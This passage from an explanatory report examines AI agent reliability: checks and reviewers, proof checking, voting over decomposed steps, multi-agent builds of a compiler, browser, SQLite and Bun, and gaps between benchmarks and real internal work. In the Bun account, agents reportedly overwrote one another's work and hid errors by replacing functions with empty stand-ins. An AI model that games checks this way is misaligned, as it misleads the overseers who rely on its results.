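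Fixed checks and model reviewers complement each other because they miss errors for different reasons. Dong compared them on scientific reports. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match their sources, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. The model reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

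In another of Dong's experiments, a program and a model looked for 140 faults planted in data. The program flagged 92 of the faulty items, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. They would have flagged about 114 if their misses had been independent. Their misses were much closer to independent than those of the language model panels, so a team with one model reviewer may gain more from adding a good fixed check than from adding another model.

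### Proofs and the goals they prove

When a program's intended behavior can be stated exactly in mathematics, a proof can show that it behaves that way for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

A proof checker largely removes the problem of accumulating errors, because the model can retry any line the checker rejects. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and the Lean community certified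 it as correct the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If a model wrote that many lines with four nines of reliability on each and nobody checked them, about 1,700 would be wrong. With a checker, the remaining limits are whether the model can find a valid step at all and how much computing its failed attempts use.

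The checker doesn't test whether the goal is the right one. Suppose the conversion script's stated goal is that every date in the output must be a real calendar date. A script that turns 4 March into 3 April meets that goal, and the checker would accept a proof that it does. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could compare the Lean version of the goal with a conjecture they had known since 1859. New software has no established statement of its goal to compare against. A full statement would have to cover rounding, faulty inputs, speed and everything the program must not change, and people or models would have to write it without a checker to catch what they left out.

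Separately written programs can expose some of these gaps. The radar specification in Ron and colleagues' experiment didn't settle how programs should measure a certain angle. The two reasonable readings gave the same answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in some borderline cases. A vote among the programs would have hidden the disagreement, but an engineer who looked at those cases could have corrected the specification.

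## Splitting work into parts that models do well

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller parts that agents do and check separately. In one experiment, it let an inexpensive model complete more than a million steps without a mistake. Small parts are easier to check than large ones. One way to check work is to see whether two models give the same answer. A program can do this immediately for a move in a game, but two models rarely write the same thousand lines of code, even when both versions are correct.

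### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that had to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost every time beyond that.

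The researchers gave each move to a separate model call. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it hadn't just been moved, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so confusion in one reply couldn't carry over to the next.

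For each move, the system collected replies until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A very long reply usually meant that the model was repeating its reasoning without making progress. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

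To choose a model, the researchers tested several on a random sample of moves and estimated what each would cost for a 95% chance of a perfect run. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest commercial model for the whole job. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the service hosting it was less dependable.

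The researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini with a required lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. That took at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round had 256 tokens, and the limit was 750. At OpenAI's list price of $1.60 per million output tokens, the replies would have cost roughly $1,300 to $3,800 in total.

One perfect run is weak evidence of how often whole runs would succeed, but strong evidence that single steps are reliable. By the formula for runs without a failure, a million correct steps support, with 95% confidence, an error rate after voting of at most 1 in 350,000 per step, which is more than five nines of reliability.

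### How voting adds nines

Suppose a step has only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer *k* ahead and contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Switching every vote to the other answer gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, with probability *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*).

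The winning sequence is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *j* is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image, the same ratio gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. Written as a probability, this is

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The chance of getting all *s* steps right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. If a single vote has a chance *p* of 99% of being right, the odds in its favor are 99 to 1, and each additional vote by which an answer leads multiplies those odds by 99.

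| Required lead | Wrong answer wins a step | A million steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically never |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically never |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 votes | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes only about one extra call per step and allows a task 99 times as long at the same success rate. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, a lead of three was enough to meet the researchers' 95% target, which implies that gpt-4.1-mini got at least 99.6% of moves right before voting.

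The two-answer case is pessimistic in one way, because wrong votes often scatter over several answers, so no single one gets far ahead. But under the formula, requiring a larger lead helps only on steps where *p* is above one half. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a lead of three picks the right answer 23% of the time and a lead of four only 16%. One such step among the million would limit the whole run's chance of success to those rates.

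### What made the puzzle easy to split

The procedure in the prompt determines every move in advance, so the experiment tested whether a model can follow a plan, not whether it can make one. The puzzle doesn't require a language model, since a short computer program can solve it.

Each call also needed only a list of 20 disks and the previous move. An engineer who takes over a half-finished program needs to know far more, including why earlier designs failed, and a short summary may leave out something important.

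Votes also had to be close to independent. When gpt-4.1-mini worked through the same 10,000 random moves twice, it never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. Discarding those long or badly formatted replies removed many of the shared errors.

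Some repeated mistakes remained. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. In two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. The replies give the same move but list different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers. If the model had made its mistake more consistently, a wrong answer would have come closer to winning the vote.

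Exact voting would have been impractical if the task had been split into large parts. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries. It would take thousands of calls to find one correct reply, and many more to find several that match.

The researchers also tried letting models decide how to split the work. In a test on multiplication, some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and reached the 95% target on six-digit ones. But multiplication has a standard method and one right answer, which most software projects lack.

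### What a software project adds

In a software project, a person or a model has to decide what the parts are and how they fit together. The chance of success is then

$$P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{plan}} \times P_{\text{interfaces}} \times P_{\text{parts}}$$

A plan is sound if the program would do what the user wants once every part does its job. Interfaces are the agreements between parts about the data they exchange, and they are sound if the parts understand each agreement the same way. In the data-conversion script, for example, one part might output dates with the day first while another expects the month first. Each part could pass its own tests, but the script's output would be wrong. The second factor is the chance of sound interfaces given a sound plan, and the third is the chance that all the parts work given both.

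Suppose a project has 100 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and a plan and interfaces that each have a 95% chance. The chance that all 100 parts are right is then 90%, and the chance that the whole project succeeds is 82%. Perfect parts would raise that only to 90%. For the project to succeed 99% of the time, with the plan, the interfaces and the full set of parts equally reliable, each of the three would have to be right 99.7% of the time. An individual part could then fail only about once in 30,000 attempts.

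Splitting a project more finely makes each part easier but adds interfaces. A hundred parts in a chain have 99 connections, but if every part exchanged data with every other, there would be 4,950. The formula also assumes that a bad plan is never fixed. Agents can revise the plan if they notice a problem in time while building, so real projects can do better than the formula predicts.

### Large programs built by many agents

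Several developers published accounts of such projects in 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an Anthropic experiment. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a maker of coding tools. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) covers how Cursor later rebuilt the database program SQLite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

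| Program | Code written | Time and cost | Human help | Known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines by 16 agents | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Tests, build checks and task structure | Can't compile every project, and its output runs slowly |
| Web browser | Over 1 million lines by hundreds of agents | About a week, with no dollar figure | Roles and instructions | Far from polished |
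| SQLite copy | 4,645 and 9,908 lines in two of the runs | $1,339 to $10,565 per run | Coordination system, and a review after each run | None on the hidden test suite |
| Bun translation | About 1 million lines by some 64 agents at a time | 11 days, about $165,000 | Translation rules and close monitoring | 19 known regressions, since fixed |

Bun's agents started with most of the plan and interfaces in place, because they kept the old program's structure and translated it file by file. They also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that the translation didn't affect. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Under METR's rule, this doesn't count as a three-year task, since much of the work divides into 1,448 separate files.

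Even so, it took a lot of supervision. Sumner spent three hours discussing translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. Agents then undid one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, agents hid errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, which required another change to the instructions. Dividing the code into about 100 packages, the main structural change, led to some 16,000 compiler errors that the agents had to fix.

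Two model reviewers checked each change, and the translation passed the full test suite before release. The 19 known regressions amount to one per 28,000 lines of the original code, which is better than four nines of reliability per line. Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two texts could easily miss. A 99% chance of no regressions would have required a rate of about one per 53 million lines.

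The compiler project shows how much agents depend on being able to split the work. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini split the job by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and most of the files with GCC, an established compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in that random selection, so each agent could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately.

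The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux, though on ordinary PC processors it needed GCC for one stage. Its own assembler and linker were still buggy. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but did not fully succeed. Compilers also have a well-known design. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner judged the result "a competent textbook implementation".

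In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, software trainer Gorman (2026) argues that long unattended runs only seem to succeed because nobody notices the failures, and that neither the browser nor the compiler worked. The compiler can build Linux, so saying it didn't work goes too far. The claim is closer to the truth for the browser, which Cursor's chief executive said "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

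A smaller project supports Gorman's warning about trusting agents' own tests. kiankyars (2026) had models from three companies build a database engine like SQLite in about 19,000 lines of code. It passed all 282 tests the models had written. It passed only 64 of the more than 1,000 queries in an outside suite, and most of the failures were due to syntax it didn't support.

### What better coordination changed

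In its SQLite experiment, Cursor also used an outside test suite, with millions of queries, and never told the agents that the suite existed. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code or internet access. Cursor gave its old and new coordination systems the same task, models and time limit, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of coordination.

After four hours, the new system passed 73–85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11–77%. One run of the old system, using Grok 4.5, became so disorganized that Cursor paused it before two hours had passed. It had accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours under the new system. It had also split the program into 54 packages, three of them for the same database language, while the new run ended up with nine.

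Many of the old system's failures were in planning and interfaces. Two planning agents would design the same component differently without knowing about each other, or keep reversing each other's edits. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. The code refers to those documents, and the compiler checks the references. A separate agent resolves conflicting edits.

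Hierarchy had already helped with the browser. When all the agents had equal status, they avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. A lock meant to stop two agents from taking the same task slowed 20 agents to the pace of two or three. Progress improved once some agents only planned and others only carried out assigned tasks.

All four model combinations eventually passed the whole hidden suite under the new system. However, four successes in four runs show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 47%, and all four runs attempted the same program. The suite checks whether queries return the right results, so a perfect score doesn't show that the database is fast or survives a crash. Lin also says that Cursor has not analyzed the published code in depth.

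The experiment also doesn't show that splitting the work made it more reliable than giving it to one model, because Cursor graded its solo runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 only informally. Those runs cost $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

### Gains from specialization and losses at handover

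Once work is split into parts, each part can go to the model that does it best. Suppose a project has ten database parts and ten interface-design parts. One model is right 99% of the time on database work and 95% on design, and another has the reverse rates. Either model alone would get all 20 parts right 54% of the time. Giving each part to the better model raises that to 82%.

But handing work from one model to another can lose information. If the parts alternate between the models, there are 19 handovers. A 1% chance of a fatal misunderstanding at each one lowers the success rate from 82% to 68%, and a chance slightly over 2% eliminates the whole gain.

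Cursor's SQLite run cost much less when a cheaper model did the workers' part. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers, and also passed the full suite. Lin thinks this works because only a few decisions in a large task need the best models, and cheaper ones can follow detailed instructions.

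A model's general reputation may not predict how well it does a particular part of a task. In Cursor's earlier work, GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding, though Lin gives no figures for that comparison. When Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the SQLite planner, it wrote less and cost slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens, so the whole run cost more. Fable 5's plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, but Cursor didn't test that explanation.

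*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest controlled evidence on dividing work. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations, while keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

| Task | Change in performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|
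| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web research, with agents exchanging messages | +9.2% |
| A planning game in which each move limits the next | −39% to −70%, depending on the kind of team |

Financial analysis divides easily into questions that agents can research separately. In the planning game, every agent needs to know what the others have done, and their messages convey only part of this. The fixed computing budget made the problem worse, because each agent in a team could do less reasoning. A customer willing to pay for more computing might therefore see a smaller drop in performance.

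Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. An agent near 99% is far above that level, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to add nines with more agents. But it is a statistical tendency across teams with a fixed budget, and their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance. A team of agents with a larger budget for checking each part could still improve on a strong agent.

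By the researchers' measure, teams whose members worked without communicating amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4-fold. Splitting the work therefore still increased errors, but by much less with a coordinator.

Choosing models by measured strength also requires testing them on the kind of part they will be given. This was easy for the puzzle, because the researchers could sample thousands of nearly identical moves with known answers. A software team might do the same for common jobs such as writing database queries, but it would have little evidence for choosing a model for a part unlike any it has seen.

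### Whether a fresh agent starts at the highest risk

The falling failure rate in METR's results is another argument against splitting. If agents fail most often early in a task, each new agent restarts at the high initial rate. A single agent with a two-hour 50% horizon and a Weibull *k* of 0.6 would have a 9% chance of finishing a 16-hour task. If eight new agents each did two hours of the work, each would have a 50% chance, and all eight would succeed only 0.4% of the time.

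The argument is valid if the risk of failure really falls as an agent works, but not if it only appears to fall because some tasks are easy and others are hard. In the earlier example, an agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest, so it completes 40% of eight-hour tasks.

Splitting each eight-hour task into four two-hour parts of the same kind, and giving each part to a new agent, leaves the overall success rate at 40%. On a task that suits the agents, each part has a 94% chance of success and all four together have a 79% chance, the same as one agent doing the whole task. On an unsuitable task, the agents almost always fail, as a single agent would. The restart argument gives 6% because it raises the average success rate on two-hour tasks to the fourth power, as if each part came from a different task drawn at random.

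Such a mixture probably explains most of the falling rate in METR's results. Direct evidence about fresh starts is mixed. In Carlini's project, new agents spent significant time finding their way around the code, and a new agent could misread something its predecessor had understood. But a new agent doesn't carry a record full of earlier mistakes, and Cursor found that it needed periodic fresh starts to keep agents from drifting off course. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, every call was a fresh start, and short replies were still right about 99.9% of the time.

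Splitting can help even if the restart argument is right, provided that a reliable check follows each part. In the 16-hour example, each two-hour part would take two attempts on average, so the agents would work through about 32 hours of task length in total. An agent that could only retry the whole task would need about 11 attempts, or about 180 hours. This advantage disappears if the check passes bad parts or if sound parts don't fit together.

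## How unfamiliar tasks change the figures

Most software projects mix work that came up thousands of times in a model's training with work that is new to it, such as reading a company's private file format or using a tool released last month. An agent can be extremely reliable at the familiar work and still fail the project because of a few unfamiliar steps.

### How a few unfamiliar steps limit a whole task

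Let *q* be the share of an agent's steps that are unfamiliar, *r* its success rate on those steps, and *a* its success rate on familiar ones. Its average success rate per step is

$$p = (1-q)\,a + q\,r$$

For an agent that never errs on familiar steps, *a* is 1, so the per-step success rate can't exceed

$$p_{\max} = 1 - q(1-r)$$

If 2% of steps are unfamiliar and the agent gets 70% of those right, it can get at most 99.4% of all steps right, even if it never fails a familiar one. At that rate, by the *p*ⁿ formula, it would finish a 100-step task about 55% of the time. The table shows how little the agent gains from improving only on familiar steps.

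| Errors on familiar steps | Average success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98.4% | 20% | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 50% | 99 |
| None | 99.4% | 55% | 115 |

Cutting errors on familiar steps to a tenth lets the agent finish tasks about 2.3 times as long, instead of ten times. Removing the remaining familiar errors adds only another 16% to that length. To reach three nines per step, the agent would also have to get 95% of unfamiliar steps right, or meet them only once in 300 steps.

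The 55% figure assumes that unfamiliar steps are spread randomly across all tasks, but they may be concentrated in a few. If one task in ten has 20 unfamiliar steps and the other nine have none, unfamiliar steps still average 2% of the total, but an agent that is perfect on familiar steps would finish 90% of the tasks. A manager who could identify the unfamiliar task in advance would get nearly perfect results on the rest.

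If the agent has a 70% chance of getting each unfamiliar step right, requiring a lead of six votes would raise that to 99.4% under the voting formula. But if it always gets the same 70% of steps right and the same 30% wrong, voting changes nothing. On whole tasks, the agents in METR's data were closer to succeeding and failing on the same tasks each time.

Tests can help in both cases if somebody knows what the right result looks like. If tests caught 90% of the errors on unfamiliar steps and every caught error was fixed, the chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 55% to 94%. Model reviewers are a weaker safeguard here, because a step that is new to the agent is probably new to them too.

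### Agents on OpenAI's and Google's own work

Benchmarks are a poor guide to *q* or *r* for a working engineer. AI companies have begun to publish records of how agents do on tasks their own staff assign, and these records are a better guide.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier reads researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several ranges of task length. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so a high success rate at that length doesn't mean the agent could have worked alone.

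In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now finish, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%.

Agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for checks on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex coding on inference software, which runs a finished model. The ceiling formula applies to kinds of task as well as to steps. If complex inference coding made up a tenth of a team's tasks and agents failed at 75% of those, the team's overall success rate couldn't exceed 92.5%, even with perfect results on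 everything else. For a 99% overall rate, such coding could make up at most one task in 75.

Google has published less detail about success rates. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research, and says humans remain involved even where agents have automated parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The remaining 12% isn't a success rate, since a person may contribute to a change the agent might have managed alone, either because company rules require it or because it's quicker than explaining the problem.

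### Naam's comparison

Naam used the two companies' data to argue that benchmark-based horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimated the 80% horizons the companies' models should have on METR's scale from a general index of benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam also compared the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours estimated for the best models of any company in September, and got ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If both comparisons use the same internal figures, the benchmark-based horizons for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours.

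A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's two figures passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2 hours 50 minutes (the geometric middle of the two-to-four-hour range). It has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and a β of 0.58, close to the 0.60 of METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6. Real work therefore seems to move the curve towards shorter tasks without changing its slope much. The curve's 99% horizon is 3 seconds, which is as unrealistic as the similar figures for METR's tasks, but it does suggest that agents fail noticeably often even on very short requests.

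This calculation combines one number from Naam's analysis with one from news reports of OpenAI's data. Two points are the minimum needed to draw a logistic curve, so they can't show whether that shape fits OpenAI's work.

### How much of the gap is real

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret this gap, according to Newsroom America. Several of the possible explanations could change Naam's ratio substantially.

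Some delegated tasks may be impossible, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke or finding a bug that isn't there. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum to the article. Impossible tasks could have a large effect at high success rates. If 10% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, success on the remaining tasks would be 89% at 12 minutes and 51% in the two-to-four-hour range. The curve through those points has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes instead of 12, which lowers Naam's ratio from 33 to about 13. The 99% horizon rises from 3 to 27 seconds.

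The human times may also be for different kinds of people. METR measures how long contractors take, and in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If its estimates fit a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours, and the ratio would fall to between 2 and 7.

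This difference is larger on short tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A researcher who writes the request doesn't need that time.

Impossible tasks and different timings could together explain the whole gap, but both corrections are guesses. The maintainer comparison involved only a few issues in one repository, and the 10% figure is just an example.

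The benchmark side of the ratio is also uncertain. Naam's figures for METR's scale come from an index rather than from runs on METR's tasks, and even analysts who use those runs disagree widely about 80% horizons.

Both internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that length barely affects difficulty on METR's tasks. There is no evidence yet that the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, but if it is, a small rise in the success rate could move OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

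Naam also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models of any company with OpenAI's and Google's internal results, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't easily make the same comparison for its models.

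Staff choose what to delegate, which could bias the internal figures in either direction. The recorded success rate will be high if researchers give agents only the jobs they expect to go well, and low if they do the quick, easy jobs themselves.

Researchers also change which tasks they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI's September report describes them delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. For example, an agent might complete 80% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones. If 60% of its tasks were routine, its overall success rate would be 60%. A better agent might complete 90% of routine tasks and 45% of difficult ones, but if researchers trusted it enough to make 70% of its tasks difficult, the recorded success rate would fall to 58.5%, even though the agent was better at both kinds of task.

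Finally, METR and OpenAI count success differently. METR's agents get complete instructions and work alone, and a program scores the result as pass or fail. In OpenAI's records, a classifier judges the outcome of an agent's conversation with a busy researcher. If the researcher adds a requirement halfway through, or corrects a misunderstanding caused by the original request, the agent presumably loses credit for an unaided success.

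### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would mainly delay the point at which agents can do a given amount of real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work double every four months, as horizons on METR's tasks recently did, they would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 20 months. If real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay gets longer every year.

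Naam argues that time horizons grow more slowly. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than the forecasts and extrapolations predicted.

The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, however, suggests faster growth. With β fixed at 0.58, it implies that the time horizon grew sixfold in roughly eight months, doubling about every three months. That is at least as fast as the growth on METR's tasks. Both results can be right if most of the improvement came between March and June, or if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The second possibility would matter more for reliability, because a longer 50% horizon would then bring little increase in the 80% horizon, let alone the 99% horizon.

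### Judgment and other domains

Benchmarks usually avoid work whose quality depends on expert judgment, such as the evaluation designs in METR's November update. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

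Ratings like these can't be converted into a time horizon. Designing an evaluation might take a person a week, but a model that produces a mediocre design hasn't failed at an identifiable step, and a hundred more tests of its code wouldn't improve the idea. Arithmetic based on per-step errors is therefore of little use for such work.

Time horizons vary widely between domains. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated them from nine existing benchmarks. Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

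These figures are old, and computer use has improved greatly since, but they show how much one weak skill can lower an agent's chance of finishing a mixed task. If failure rates are constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for clicking through menus has an 81% chance of finishing 30 minutes of coding. Adding 2 minutes of clicking, which a person planning the work would consider a small detail, lowers that chance to 41%.

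Such a weakness may have causes other than unfamiliarity. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent may know which button to press but miss it. Better tools could fix that without making the model better at handling new situations.

METR also found kinds of work for which a time horizon makes little sense. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success did not correlate significantly with what the client paid. A company's own measure of a job's size therefore may not predict how often agents fail at it.

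### Four causes behind lower success

Agents may do worse at real work because the task is unlike their training, but there are at least three other reasons. The data-conversion script from METR's test set can illustrate all four.

The task becomes *novel* if the files use a format invented last week, even if the documentation explains it fully. The agent lacks *context* if the format is ordinary but only a colleague knows that records from before 2010 have their dates reversed. The goal is *vague* if the request is to "make the data usable". The *grading* is stricter if a reviewer also wants readable code, tests and sensible error messages.

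These difficulties have different remedies. Someone can write down what the colleague knows in an afternoon, and an agent can ask about a vague goal. Formatting rules and extra tests can deal with some of a reviewer's complaints. Novelty is the only difficulty that depends mainly on how well the model itself handles something new.

In the original study, METR's researchers scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that mark differences from real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. The factors include changing environments, limited resources and competition with other agents, so a messy task can still have a familiar subject. If the messier tasks were also longer, length explains part of the low success rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier,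 so the 30% figure is far out of date as a measure of current ability.

Stricter grading is easier to separate from the other causes, because reviewers can grade the same code by a loose standard and a strict one. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from its earlier trial with human developers. The agent's code often did its main job but wasn't ready to use. The tasks were the same under both standards, so novelty can't explain the difference in results.

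Grading can also limit the success rate. If reviewers reject one in twenty solutions that pass all the tests, the success rate can't exceed 95% on tasks of any length, so the agent has no 99% horizon by the reviewers' standard. Whether that standard is right depends on how the software will be used. A researcher may throw a script away after one experiment, but a company that maintains a program for ten years has good reason to care about more than whether it runs.

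The contractors first had to learn the code, so the gap between them and the maintainers gives a rough idea of how much context matters, at least for people. An agent usually starts in the same position as the contractors. If OpenAI's agents often lacked facts that their users took for granted, missing context could explain much of the gap between real work and benchmarks.

### Tests that come closer to novelty itself

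METR's task set may be unusually familiar to current models. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most of the tasks in a critical range of lengths were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. That range had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more would raise the horizon significantly. The article argues that the results may not carry over to other software work, because the tasks resemble what the companies are already working on. It doesn't accuse the companies of training for METR's test.

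A model may also have seen the tasks themselves. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in the largest part of METR's 2025 set to a list of contamination risks. Eleven families had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no published solutions. METR's results for Opus 4.6 without the public tasks can't isolate an effect of familiarity, because the public and private groups contain different tasks.

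Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests were better controlled. They changed only the wording of the instructions, keeping the task and its grading the same, and many agents did worse. This isolates the effect of one small kind of novelty, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent has to learn a new idea, because the reworded task requires the same ideas as the original.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in the announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and that it has become better at exploring unfamiliar environments.

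MindStudio, a software vendor, says in an analysis of the results that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart did not. The size of Astra's improvement over those models is therefore unclear. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a perfect score on the test isn't proof of general intelligence.

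Even with those reservations, the score is strong evidence against a fixed limit on how well models can handle new situations. In the ceiling formula, *r* can be very high when the agent can explore quickly and safely and see at once what each action does. Software work sometimes allows this, as when an agent tries out an unfamiliar library on its own machine, but not when each experiment takes a day of computing or a wrong command deletes a customer's records.

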